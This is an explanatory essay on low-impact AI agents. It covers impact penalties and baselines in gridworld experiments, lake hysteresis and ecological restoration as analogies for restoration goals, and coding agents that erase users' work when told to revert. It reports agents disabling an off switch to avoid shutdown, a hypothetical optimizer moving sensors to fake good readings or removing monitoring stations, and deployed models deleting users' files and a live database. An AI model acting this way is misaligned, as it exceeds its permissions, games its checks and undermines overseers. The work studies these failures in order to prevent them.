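Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s. Suppose it could earn 10, 10 and 5 on three such goals after doing nothing, and 10, 4 and 6 after walking through a vase. The sizes of the changes add up to 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by the do-nothing total of 25 gives a penalty of 0.28. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the agent loses about 0.19 of reward. It would walk around the vase if the detour reduced its reward by less than that.

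Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals produced cautious behaviour, even though none described a side effect. They attribute this to overlapping abilities, since damage that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many others, including the one the designer intended.

In the example, the gain from 5 to 6 added as much to the penalty as an equal loss would have. Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that prevents its own shutdown can do more than it could if it were off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Krakovna and colleagues' test world with an off switch, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but left it alone when gains counted too. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from improving anything.

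The results for the three main worlds were as follows:

| World and distance measure | Starting-state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Passes | Passes |
| Vase, measures that count only irreversible losses | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase, measures that also count gains or reversible changes | Passes | Puts the vase back | Passes |
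| Box, unreachability | Traps the box | Traps the box | Traps the box |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The researchers tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the best, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failures. Unreachability passes the Sushi test with a starting-state baseline only because the start is unreachable whatever the agent does, which makes the penalty constant and therefore useless. An agent trained with one version of attainable utility and an inaction baseline sometimes left the vase alone, probably because its training had not settled.

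### Keeping future tasks possible

Stepwise inaction passes every test in the table with a good distance measure, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. To fix this, both teams simulated what would happen later if the agent stopped acting after its latest action, and compared that with what would happen if it had skipped that action too.

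Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, showed that this repair is incomplete and proposed a different method. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place, so their agent earns extra reward for leaving future tasks possible. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent could complete a task in n steps, the task is worth γⁿ. If the agent breaks a vase, every task that needs the vase intact is worth zero.

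On its own, this reward brings interference back. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it, so the agent took the dish in every episode. The researchers fixed this by adding an imaginary reference agent that does nothing from the beginning until the future task starts, then attempts the same task. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward for the task is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. When the reference agent can't do the task because someone has eaten the sushi in its world, the real agent gets no reward for keeping the task possible. The researchers proved that, in any world without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

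The exact version avoided both interference and side effects wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A version that estimated the values with a neural network could handle that puzzle, where it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. In the Sushi world, adding the reference agent to this version cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per episode.

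### When undoing is the right thing

The future-task method uses the inaction baseline, because its reference agent does nothing from the beginning. This baseline had made agents put the vase back on the belt, but Krakovna and colleagues defended the choice with an example. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, even when later effects are simulated, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the inaction baseline, the vase is intact in the comparison state, so the agent closes the door.

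Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the difference is whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase was the task in the Vase world, so the agent shouldn't undo it. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. They suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

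Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh side effects that come with the finished state. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved and suggested tracing cause and effect instead, so that the agent would leave alone whatever follows from completing the task and could undo the rest.

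The age of the effect also matters. In their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) thought that some short-term offsetting, such as closing the door, is desirable, but that undoing changes made long ago could cause severe harm because people may have come to depend on them. If an agent built a footbridge ten years ago, people may since have chosen homes or jobs on the other side of the river. An inaction baseline has no bridge in it, so the agent would have a reason to take down its own bridge, even though other people's later choices depend on it.

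### When nothing stays still

In the gridworlds above, the researchers could compute exactly what would have happened without the agent. That is much harder in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid where each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small changes can spread widely, and some levels contain "spawners" that create new living cells at random. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns, and the researchers measure its effects on the other patterns.

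When a level contains random spawners, many different states could have existed without the agent, so Wainwright and Eckersley used a distribution of states as the baseline for grading agents. They ran a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the agent had taken, then recorded the next 1,000 states. They also recorded 1,000 states starting from the one the agent left behind, and compared how often each type of cell appeared in each place. Even when the agent touched none of the random patterns, chance made the two samples differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells.

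This grading method required too much simulation to use in training, so they trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty. The penalty worked badly where there were spawners. Agents destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the grid closer to its original layout, and preferred destroying the spawners to letting them produce anything. This resembles the Sushi result, but in a larger and less predictable world. A lake agency that treated every new plant as a departure from 1950 would have a similar reason to remove whatever spreads seeds.

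Attainable utility preservation did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is good evidence that the penalty can work beyond the smallest gridworlds, though SafeLife is still a grid with fixed rules.

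Lindner and colleagues worried more about the real world, where almost any action eventually changes something large, such as the weather. If the penalty counts all these changes, it is large for everything the agent does, and the agent stops acting. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. Predicting consequences more accurately makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of these irrelevant changes. One suggestion was to compare probabilities, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of single histories.

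Averaging introduces its own problem. In an example from the future-tasks paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and shouldn't break the vase itself in the others. To tell the cases apart, the agent has to know whether this particular person would have knocked over this particular vase. An average doesn't include that information, and it is unclear how anyone could get it without a simulator.

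Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore always includes a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues added that the ordinary inaction baseline fails in the same way if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. An AI system that ran the lake's sewage works would have this problem every day, because without its actions the lake would fill with sewage. The designer would need a different default, such as "run the pumps as the previous operator did".

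The distance measure can also mislead. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It therefore prefers a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. There is also no reliable way to find a good λ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, agents began to cause side effects when λ was small and never reached the goal when it was above 1. The usual approach is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job, but an agent that did nothing at one value may cause harm at the next.

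### From gridworlds to language models

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses these penalties in gridworlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and in one world the vat stands on the shortest path. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to save time and so freed the trapped person in 98.7 per cent of episodes. With a penalty based on stepwise inaction, it smashed the vat and freed the person in only 0.3 per cent. The person was already trapped, so the penalty treated leaving them there as no change.

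Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. In a world with an empty vat, the same agent still went round it. The penalty worked, but the agent needed separate information that the starting state contained something to fix. A restoration goal provides that information by naming a better past state.

For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly adapted the idea or replaced it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation into a method that has several weaker overseers score an agent's proposed action against a cautious default and adjusts λ as errors occur. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a theoretical design that avoids the usual choice of λ by ranking low impact above the task but below deference to humans and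 truthfulness.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a more direct penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. This penalty requires specifying the harm in advance, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary, and it still removed less than half of the harm.

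Other recent work doesn't use a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks that checks whether the user authorised each change an agent made, as well as whether the final state is right. Each task must specify which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. This avoids having to work out what would have happened otherwise, but the permissions have to be written for every task.

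*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them exactly, can only compensate for them, or can do neither. According to the paper, a better model or prompt can't make an action already taken easier to undo, so developers have to build tools whose actions are easier to reverse.

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no rerun of the Sushi or Vase tests on language-model agents, so the gridworld results are best read as demonstrations of what a score rewards. Any agent that fully maximises a score with a starting-state baseline will take the sushi if the penalty it avoids is larger than the reward it gives up, because that comparison doesn't depend on the size of the world. We can't learn from the gridworlds how closely a language-model agent follows such a score when it has also learned from human text that people dislike having their food taken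 away.

### Using two baselines in one goal

Krakovna and colleagues define interference by a formal test that also applies to restoration goals. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, it could still score better by doing something other than the default. A restoration goal fails this test by design, because its purpose is to make the agent change what would otherwise happen. An inaction baseline can't replace the past state as the target, because an agent with that target would get a perfect score for leaving the lake polluted.

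But a goal can use both baselines, each for different features:

minimise d(f(s), f(past state)) + λ · d(g(s), g(inaction state))

Here f selects the features to restore, such as the damaged files in the scrambled folder, and g selects everything else. Wednesday's report would exist if the agent had done nothing, so deleting it now lowers the agent's score. This improves on the default, a starting-state baseline, which keeps everything else as it was when the agent started. With that baseline, the agent would have a reason to delete any file a colleague added while the agent was working.

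The combined goal works less well for the lake, because cleaning the lake causes other changes. Suppose cleaner water brings back terns. They would be absent if the agency had done nothing, so if the penalty counts gains, an optimizer has a reason to scare them off, just as the agent had a reason to put the vase back on the belt. If the penalty counts only losses, it gives the optimizer no reason to remove the terns, or any invasive weed that thrives in clean water.

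The agency could instead require that everything else be at least as good as it would have been without the project. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline roughly this way, as a level of performance to compare against rather than a state to stay close to. The agency would then have to list which things, such as terns and weeds, are good or bad, and impact penalties were meant to avoid that kind of list. The list is short for a folder, since repairing a few files rarely changes anything else, but for a lake the agency would have to keep adding to it as new species arrived.

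## When the past state cannot be reached

A goal with two baselines still requires some set of actions that restores the past state, and often none exists. A lake can stay murky after the pollution has stopped, an extinct fish stays extinct, and even a perfect copy of a lost place has a different history from the original. An optimizer with an unreachable goal never finishes, so somebody has to decide what it should do about the remaining difference.

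### A lake that stays murky

In a clear, shallow lake, large plants hold the mud in place and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that eat algae. *Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2013) describes how fertiliser washing into the lake changes this. Algae cloud the water and a film covers the plants' leaves, so the plants die from lack of light. Fish then eat the exposed zooplankton, the algae multiply, and the loose mud rises more easily into the water. Even if farmers then use less fertiliser, the plants can't easily regrow in the dark. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system does not return by the path it came, so undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change.

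The standard model of such a lake is a single equation:

dX/dt = a − bX + X²/(1 + X²)

X is the phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from farms and sewage, and b is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water, for example by settling. (This b is unrelated to the baseline b.) The last term is the feedback, the phosphorus that the lake returns to its water. It is small when X is low, rises steeply at intermediate X and levels off near 1. All quantities are scaled, so they have no units.

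The lake settles where dX/dt is zero, so where a = bX − X²/(1 + X²). With b = 0.52, the right-hand side rises until X is about 0.31, falls until X is about 0.96, and then rises again. The inflows at those two turning points are 0.0735 and 0.0196. Between them the lake has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in:

| Inflow a | X while the inflow is rising | X while the inflow is falling again |
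|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The lake turns murky when the inflow passes 0.0735, but it clears only when the inflow falls below 0.0196, a cut of nearly three-quarters.

A small change in b can determine whether cutting the inflow clears the lake. With b = 0.6, Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, find that the lake turns murky at an inflow of 0.1021 and clears when the inflow is cut by only 12 per cent, to 0.0898. When b is at most 0.5, the lake can stay murky even with no inflow, because b(1 + X²) = X then has a solution. For b = 0.49 the solutions are 0.82 and 1.22, and with no inflow a lake that starts above 0.82 moves to 1.22 and stays there.

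The agency would then have to change something other than the inflow. Mäler and colleagues suggest changing b, for example by releasing fish that alter the food web. In the model, the agency could also remove enough phosphorus to bring X below 0.82, after which the lake would clear by itself. The agency would have difficulty knowing in advance which kind of lake it has, because estimates of these parameters vary considerably between lakes.

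Real lakes show the same pattern. The Veluwemeer in the Netherlands lost its underwater plants in the late 1960s, when phosphorus exceeded 200 micrograms per litre, and the plants returned only once phosphorus was below 100. The main obstacle to their return was mud that wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up, not phosphorus from the sediment. So the model can correctly predict the shape of a recovery even when it assumes the wrong mechanism.

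Restoring the causes of a past state need not restore the state. Suppose the 1950 lake had an inflow of 0.05 and an X of 0.13. If the lake is now murky and the agency returns the inflow to 0.05, X is 1.31, about ten times its 1950 value. To clear the water, the agency has to hold the inflow below 0.0196 for a while before letting it rise back to 0.05. If the inflow is a listed feature, an optimizer counts this temporary reduction as a departure from 1950, and an optimizer that plans only one step ahead may never make it.

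Progress so far is also a poor guide to whether the lake will clear. As the agency cuts the inflow from 0.0735 to 0.0196, X falls from 1.44 to 0.96, only about a third of the eventual improvement. The rest follows the last small cut, so an agency that gives up because progress is slow may stop just before the lake clears.

Scientists don't agree on what to call such a lake. Wagener calls it reversible if b is 0.52, while *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021) puts it in a separate "hysteretic" class. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2024), Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton's definition, under which the lake would be irreversible because recovery takes a larger change than the damage did. They examined 91 articles that relied on these concepts and found that about three-quarters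 never defined them. The IPCC's definition is more useful for setting goals because it defines irreversibility relative to a stated time scale. An agency that calls the 1950 lake unreachable should likewise specify by what date and by what means.

### How far damaged ecosystems recover

In *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017) collected data from 3,035 plots around the world that were recovering from damage such as logging, mining and nutrient pollution. They compared two measurements from each recovery with a reference value from either the same ecosystem before the damage or a similar undisturbed one nearby. They then calculated the recovery debt, the average yearly shortfall during recovery.

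Suppose a meadow should have 100 butterflies. It has 20 when recovery starts, and the number rises steadily to 80 over 20 years. The average over the period is 50, so the meadow's recovery debt is 50 per cent a year, even though it ends only 20 per cent short.

The estimated debts were 46–51 per cent for the abundance of organisms, 27–33 per cent for species diversity, 32–42 per cent for carbon cycling and 31–41 per cent for nitrogen cycling. Ecosystems recovering from nutrient pollution, the problem at our lake, had the largest abundance debts, at 52–63 per cent. An optimizer that scores only the final state does not count these losses, so it does not favour a 10-year recovery over a 50-year one.

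Some of the debt may not be a loss, however. In more than a third of the measures, the ecosystem started above its reference value, and Moreno-Mateos and colleagues counted the excess as harm. Counting it that way makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but less sense for extra birds.

Other researchers report more encouraging figures. *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* (Murcia, Aronson and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis of 89 restoration projects, in which restored sites reached 80–86 per cent of the biodiversity and ecosystem services of their reference sites. In another, covering 621 wetlands, sites reached 75 per cent of reference values within 50 to 100 years. These results don't contradict the recovery debt, because they measure how much a site has recovered and leave out what it lacked in the meantime.

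More recent work also finds partial recovery. *Increased but not pristine soil organic carbon stocks in restored ecosystems* (Ascenzi, Hilbers and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 meta-analyses. Restored land held on average 45 per cent more soil carbon than degraded land, but 38 per cent less than pristine land. The shortfall was 14 per cent in forests and 50 per cent in wetlands, though the wetland figure is uncertain (range 14 to 87 per cent).

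Haase, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning*, synthesised 66 studies of streams restored by measures such as reshaping the channel, replanting the banks or removing barriers. None of the nine ecosystem functions they examined moved detectably towards reference conditions as the restored streams aged. The studies showed few clear gaps to close, however, so this result is less bad than it sounds. Only photosynthesis differed significantly between degraded and reference streams, and only nitrate uptake, which was lower in restored streams, differed significantly between restored and reference streams.

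### Whether to lower the target

If full recovery is rare, perhaps restorers should aim for something else. Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2009), in *Novel ecosystems*, distinguish historical, hybrid and novel ecosystems. Historical ecosystems remain within their past range, hybrid ones have left that range but keep some of their old character, and novel ones have completely changed in their species or functions. They concede that the line between hybrid and novel is somewhat arbitrary.

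One example from Hobbs and colleagues is abandoned farmland in south-western Australia that used to be eucalyptus woodland. The soil still holds extra phosphorus, few native seeds arrive, and weeds outcompete the seedlings. Restoring the woodland would take intense effort, and the weeds could invade again. In such places, Hobbs and colleagues want managers to weigh the costs and sometimes accept the non-native species. Removing non-native species can also harm native ones. Many Californian butterflies, for instance, now depend on non-native plants for food.

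Murcia and colleagues reply that nobody has shown these thresholds to be irreversible, and that restorers have often crossed back over them. At Lanphere Dunes in California, workers began pulling out invasive beachgrass and ice plant by hand in 1992. They cleared an 11-hectare pilot area within five years and native plants took over, although workers still have to remove some returning invaders every year. In south-western Australia, the mining company Alcoa has also restored jarrah forest, with plant communities comparable to those of unmined forest. Murcia and colleagues fear that companies could use the "novel" label as a "license to trash", and argue that the label lowers standards. In a reply, Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) accused their critics of misrepresenting the concept and using evidence selectively.

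The two sides disagree less about individual sites than their tone suggests. Hobbs and colleagues think restoration remains feasible for at least some hybrid ecosystems, and Murcia and colleagues accept that there isn't enough money to restore every damaged one. They disagree mainly about the default. Murcia and colleagues treat every ecosystem as a candidate for restoration until someone has assessed it, whereas labeling an ecosystem "novel" can rule out restoration before anyone tries it. The lake model supports Murcia and colleagues on thresholds, since a lake with b = 0.52 does recover, but it also supports Hobbs and colleagues on how difficult recovery can be.

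The default matters more when an optimizer does the work. If it is allowed to declare the 1950 lake unreachable and substitute an easier target, doing so is the simplest way to get a good score. Someone who doesn't benefit from the easier target should make the decision, preferably by criteria written in advance. Shen and Normand recommend adapting a framework from endangered-species conservation that describes when to abandon the historical state. The agency can also keep publishing the distance to the original target next to the new one, so that everyone can see how much it has given up.

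### A copy without the history

The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in "Faking Nature" (1982) that something would still be missing even if every feature of the restored place matched 1950. He was attacking the claim that a company may destroy a wild place if it later rebuilds one just as good. Elliot compared the rebuilt place to a forged painting, which is worth less than the original even if nobody can tell them apart, because part of a painting's value lies in who made it and when. He thought part of a wild place's value lies in its unbroken natural origin. Eric Katz went further in the 1990s, arguing that a restored place is a human artefact and that making one extends people's domination of nature.

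Andrew Light and Eric Higgs accept part of this. Alagona and colleagues report that the two warn against "malicious" restoration projects, which provide a moral excuse for new destruction, but defend restoration that lets natural processes resume. William Jordan compares restoration to music or dance, where a new performance isn't a forgery of the last one. The comparison suits a hay meadow that people have mown for centuries better than it suits an old forest.

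None of these replies shows that a copy has the history of the original. But history is only part of a place's value, and much of that history survives when people repair a place instead of replacing it. Our lake has kept its basin, its mud and probably many of its plants since 1950. Elliot's argument is therefore much stronger against allowing someone to destroy a lake than against cleaning up an already polluted one.

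Biologists have a similar dispute about extinct species. *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (Davinack and Daniels, 2026) discusses a company's claim to have revived the dire wolf by making 20 edits to 14 genes in grey-wolf cells. The dire-wolf and grey-wolf lineages separated about 5.7 million years ago, and the edited animals descend from grey wolves whatever they look like. An animal grown from a frozen dire-wolf embryo would be different, because the extinct population itself would have produced the embryo. Davinack and Daniels distinguish restoring a lineage from restoring its genetic diversity, traits, ecological role or the community it lived in, and want a separate test of success for each.

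An optimizer can reproduce the features of a past state, but it cannot restore continuity with that state once it is broken. After the original is gone, this limit doesn't affect the optimizer's choices, because no plan can restore continuity. Continuity matters while the original still exists. If the score depends only on final features, repairing an 1820 house and replacing it with an exact replica score the same, so the optimizer chooses whichever is cheaper. The owners also need a rule about actions, such as a ban on removing repairable original material.

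### Why a bounded goal doesn't bound effort

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fixed target doesn't give an optimizer a natural place to stop. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, the AI can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If its only aim is to make success as likely as possible, it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check better.

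Suppose the optimizer's score for the lake is the probability that the water meets the target. The optimizer starts with 5 per cent doubt, and each round of surveys and repairs removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first round raises the score by 4.5 percentage points, the second by 0.45 and the third by 0.045. The gain never reaches zero, so if effort carries no penalty, another round is always worthwhile. More money, land and computing power would all help, as would control over the farms, because a farmer might spill fertiliser next year. If each round instead carried a penalty of 0.1 points, the optimizer would stop after two.

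The extinct whitefish make this worse because there is always some chance that a population survives in another lake or that a museum has usable cells. An optimizer with no penalty for effort would therefore keep searching. A person would stop much earlier because she has other things to do, but the formula includes no other goals. This argument applies to agents that maximise a score, and language-model agents may not.

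### Everything since 1950

When an optimizer can't close one gap with the past state, it works on the others. If it can do nothing more about the whitefish, it spends any spare money on whatever else still counts as a difference from 1950, such as the houses.

A broader goal exposes more to this risk. Suppose the instruction is to return the whole valley to its 1950 condition. Most of the people who live there were born later, so they count as deviations. The lake agency also counts if it dates from the 1970s, as do the law that limits fertiliser and everything scientists have since learned about phosphorus and algae. The monitoring stations count too, and removing them would improve the true score while making it harder for anyone to check. Even the optimizer is a deviation, since nobody had one in 1950. The optimizer can treat people as deviations without being hostile to them, because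 the distance measure counts every difference it covers, harmful or not.

As with the houses, a low feature weight would only delay the problem. The agency has to exclude people and institutions from the distance altogether, and forbid harming them as a means of improving something else. (Whether time has made an old injustice legitimate is a separate question.)

Knowledge needs explicit protection because the restored lake depends on it. In 1950, farmers around the lake were about to start using more fertiliser, and few people knew what it would do to the lake. A complete return to 1950 would bring back the clear water but also erase what people have learned about fertiliser since, so the lake could turn murky again.

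### Testing rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a tolerance. The agency could accept any phosphorus level up to 10 micrograms per litre instead of 8. The optimizer then has no reason to remove the last two micrograms, but it can still spend without limit to make sure the level is no higher than 10.

A confidence threshold deals with that by declaring the job done once the probability of success reaches, say, 95 per cent. But it doesn't say which plan to use. Bostrom objected that an agent that settles for "good enough" may still choose an extreme plan, because an extreme plan is also good enough. Suppose the agency considers three:

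| Plan | Chance that the lake meets the target | Chance suggested by the readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up farms and sewage, then survey | 96% | 96% | 50 million |
| Do the same, buy all the farmland and post guards | 99.5% | 99.5% | 2 billion |
| Move the sensors to the cleanest bay | 20% | 97% | 1 million |

An optimizer that maximises the probability of success buys the farmland. With a 95 per cent threshold, it may choose either of the first two plans. If the agency asks for the cheapest plan that passes and judges by the readings, the agency gets the third. An independent survey rules out the third plan, and a budget of 60 million rules out the second. The budget has to cover everything the optimizer uses, including land or equipment it gets without paying. Otherwise, the optimizer can get around the limit.

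Hysteresis also creates a budget problem. If the money runs out when the inflow has fallen from 0.0735 to 0.03, the lake will still be murky even though the agency has cut the inflow by about 60 per cent. The agency should therefore estimate before it starts whether it can afford to cut the inflow far enough for the lake to clear. If it can't, a smaller project, such as protecting a bay that is still clear, may be a better use of the money.

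The threshold also has to allow for what nobody can restore. If the agency scores the missing whitefish as a gap of 1 and accepts no substitute, the total distance can never fall below 1. A rule to stop at 0.5 would then never take effect, and the optimizer would continue until it had spent the whole budget.

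## What AI agents do when told to revert, reset or clean up

A coding agent can usually restore a past state because software keeps exact copies. But by the time someone asks the agent to undo its work, the folder often contains the user's edits too, and the quickest commands for going back erase those edits along with the agent's.

### A reset in three files

Most programmers use Git, a version control program that stores snapshots of a project, called commits. A named line of commits is a branch. People edit the files in an ordinary folder, and an edit is generally safe only once someone commits it.

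Suppose the programmer made a commit on Tuesday. On Wednesday her agent rewrote login.py and broke it. The same day she changed some figures in prices.py and started a new file, notes.txt, but committed neither. She now tells the agent to reset the branch, meaning that it should throw away its own rewrite. The agent could do this in several ways:

| File | Change since Tuesday | Restore login.py only | Hard reset | Hard reset, then clean |
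|---|---|---|---|---|
| login.py | Agent's rewrite | Back to Tuesday | Back to Tuesday | Back to Tuesday |
| prices.py | Programmer's edit | Edit kept | Edit lost | Edit lost |
| notes.txt | Programmer's new file | Kept | Kept | Deleted |

A hard reset returns every file that Git tracks to the last commit. It doesn't affect notes.txt, which Git doesn't track yet. Git's clean command deletes untracked files, and with certain options it also deletes files that the programmer has told Git to ignore, which often hold passwords and local settings. Git can't restore the deleted files because it never had a copy.

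The reset and the clean together match Tuesday's commit exactly, but the programmer wanted the inaction baseline, which includes her own edits.

This example is easy because each file has only one author. If she had also edited login.py, restoring that file would erase her edit, so the agent would have to separate her changes from its own line by line. If she had written new code that relied on the agent's rewrite, the agent might not be able to remove its own work without breaking hers.

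### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide commands like the ones above. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the models were working.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) suggests one reason an agent might remove a user's edits. In the study, agents took turns working on the same files. The transcripts suggest that they often mistook a predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, when the edits served a separate requirement. An agent might make the same mistake about a user's edits. The researchers gave some agents the edit history to test whether knowing who had changed what would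 help them preserve each other's work. The history also made it easier for agents to restore their own earlier versions.

To discourage this behaviour, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex by reinforcement learning with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked. The model earned reward if it did not revert those edits. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex program, through which people use the model, to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

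OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, compares four models on avoiding destructive actions and on reverting their own work (higher scores are better):

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

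The avoidance score measures whether a model keeps the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The other two scores come from long sessions in which the model has to revert its own changes and leave a simulated user's work alone without being told about it. OpenAI doesn't define these two scores exactly, but their names suggest that "user work preserved" is the share of runs in which the user's changes survived, and "perfect reversion" is the share in which the model also removed all of its own changes.

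GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoidance but almost nothing on both measures of reversion, where it did worse than its predecessor. A model that refused to undo anything would score zero on perfect reversion but would preserve all of the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 on preserving the user's work, which suggests that it did act and usually destroyed the user's changes along with its own. Its training had rewarded it for leaving a user's edits alone during other work, but this apparently didn't carry over to tasks that asked it to revert changes.

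GPT-5.5 achieved perfect reversion in 52 per cent of runs, up from 18 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but most of the gain seems to have come from removing its own changes more thoroughly. If perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, GPT-5.4 Thinking fully removed its own changes in about a third of the runs in which it preserved that work (0.18 / 0.53), and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths (0.52 / 0.57). The share of runs in which the user lost work fell only from 47 to 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs.

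OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so users shouldn't expect to lose work 43 per cent of the time. But the agents failed that often even after OpenAI had trained them for this task, which is a good reason for users to commit their own edits before asking an agent to revert anything.

### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to complete tasks without overwriting user changes and data that the testers had deliberately put in their way:

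| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol left the user's data alone in 83 per cent of runs, but in almost half of those it failed to complete the task correctly. The combined score is more useful, because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing very little. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain the slightly lower avoidance score. The section on destructive actions doesn't report scores for perfect reversion or user work preserved.

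OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, though it rarely did so.

### Deleted home folders

Within days, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac. This happened during a cleanup task, according to Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026). it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a company's live database: "This has never happened to me before with any other model, ever."

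Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports. Most involved full access mode, without a sandbox (a barrier that keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer) and without automatic review of risky commands. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, system prompts telling the model to be especially persistent made the behaviour worse.

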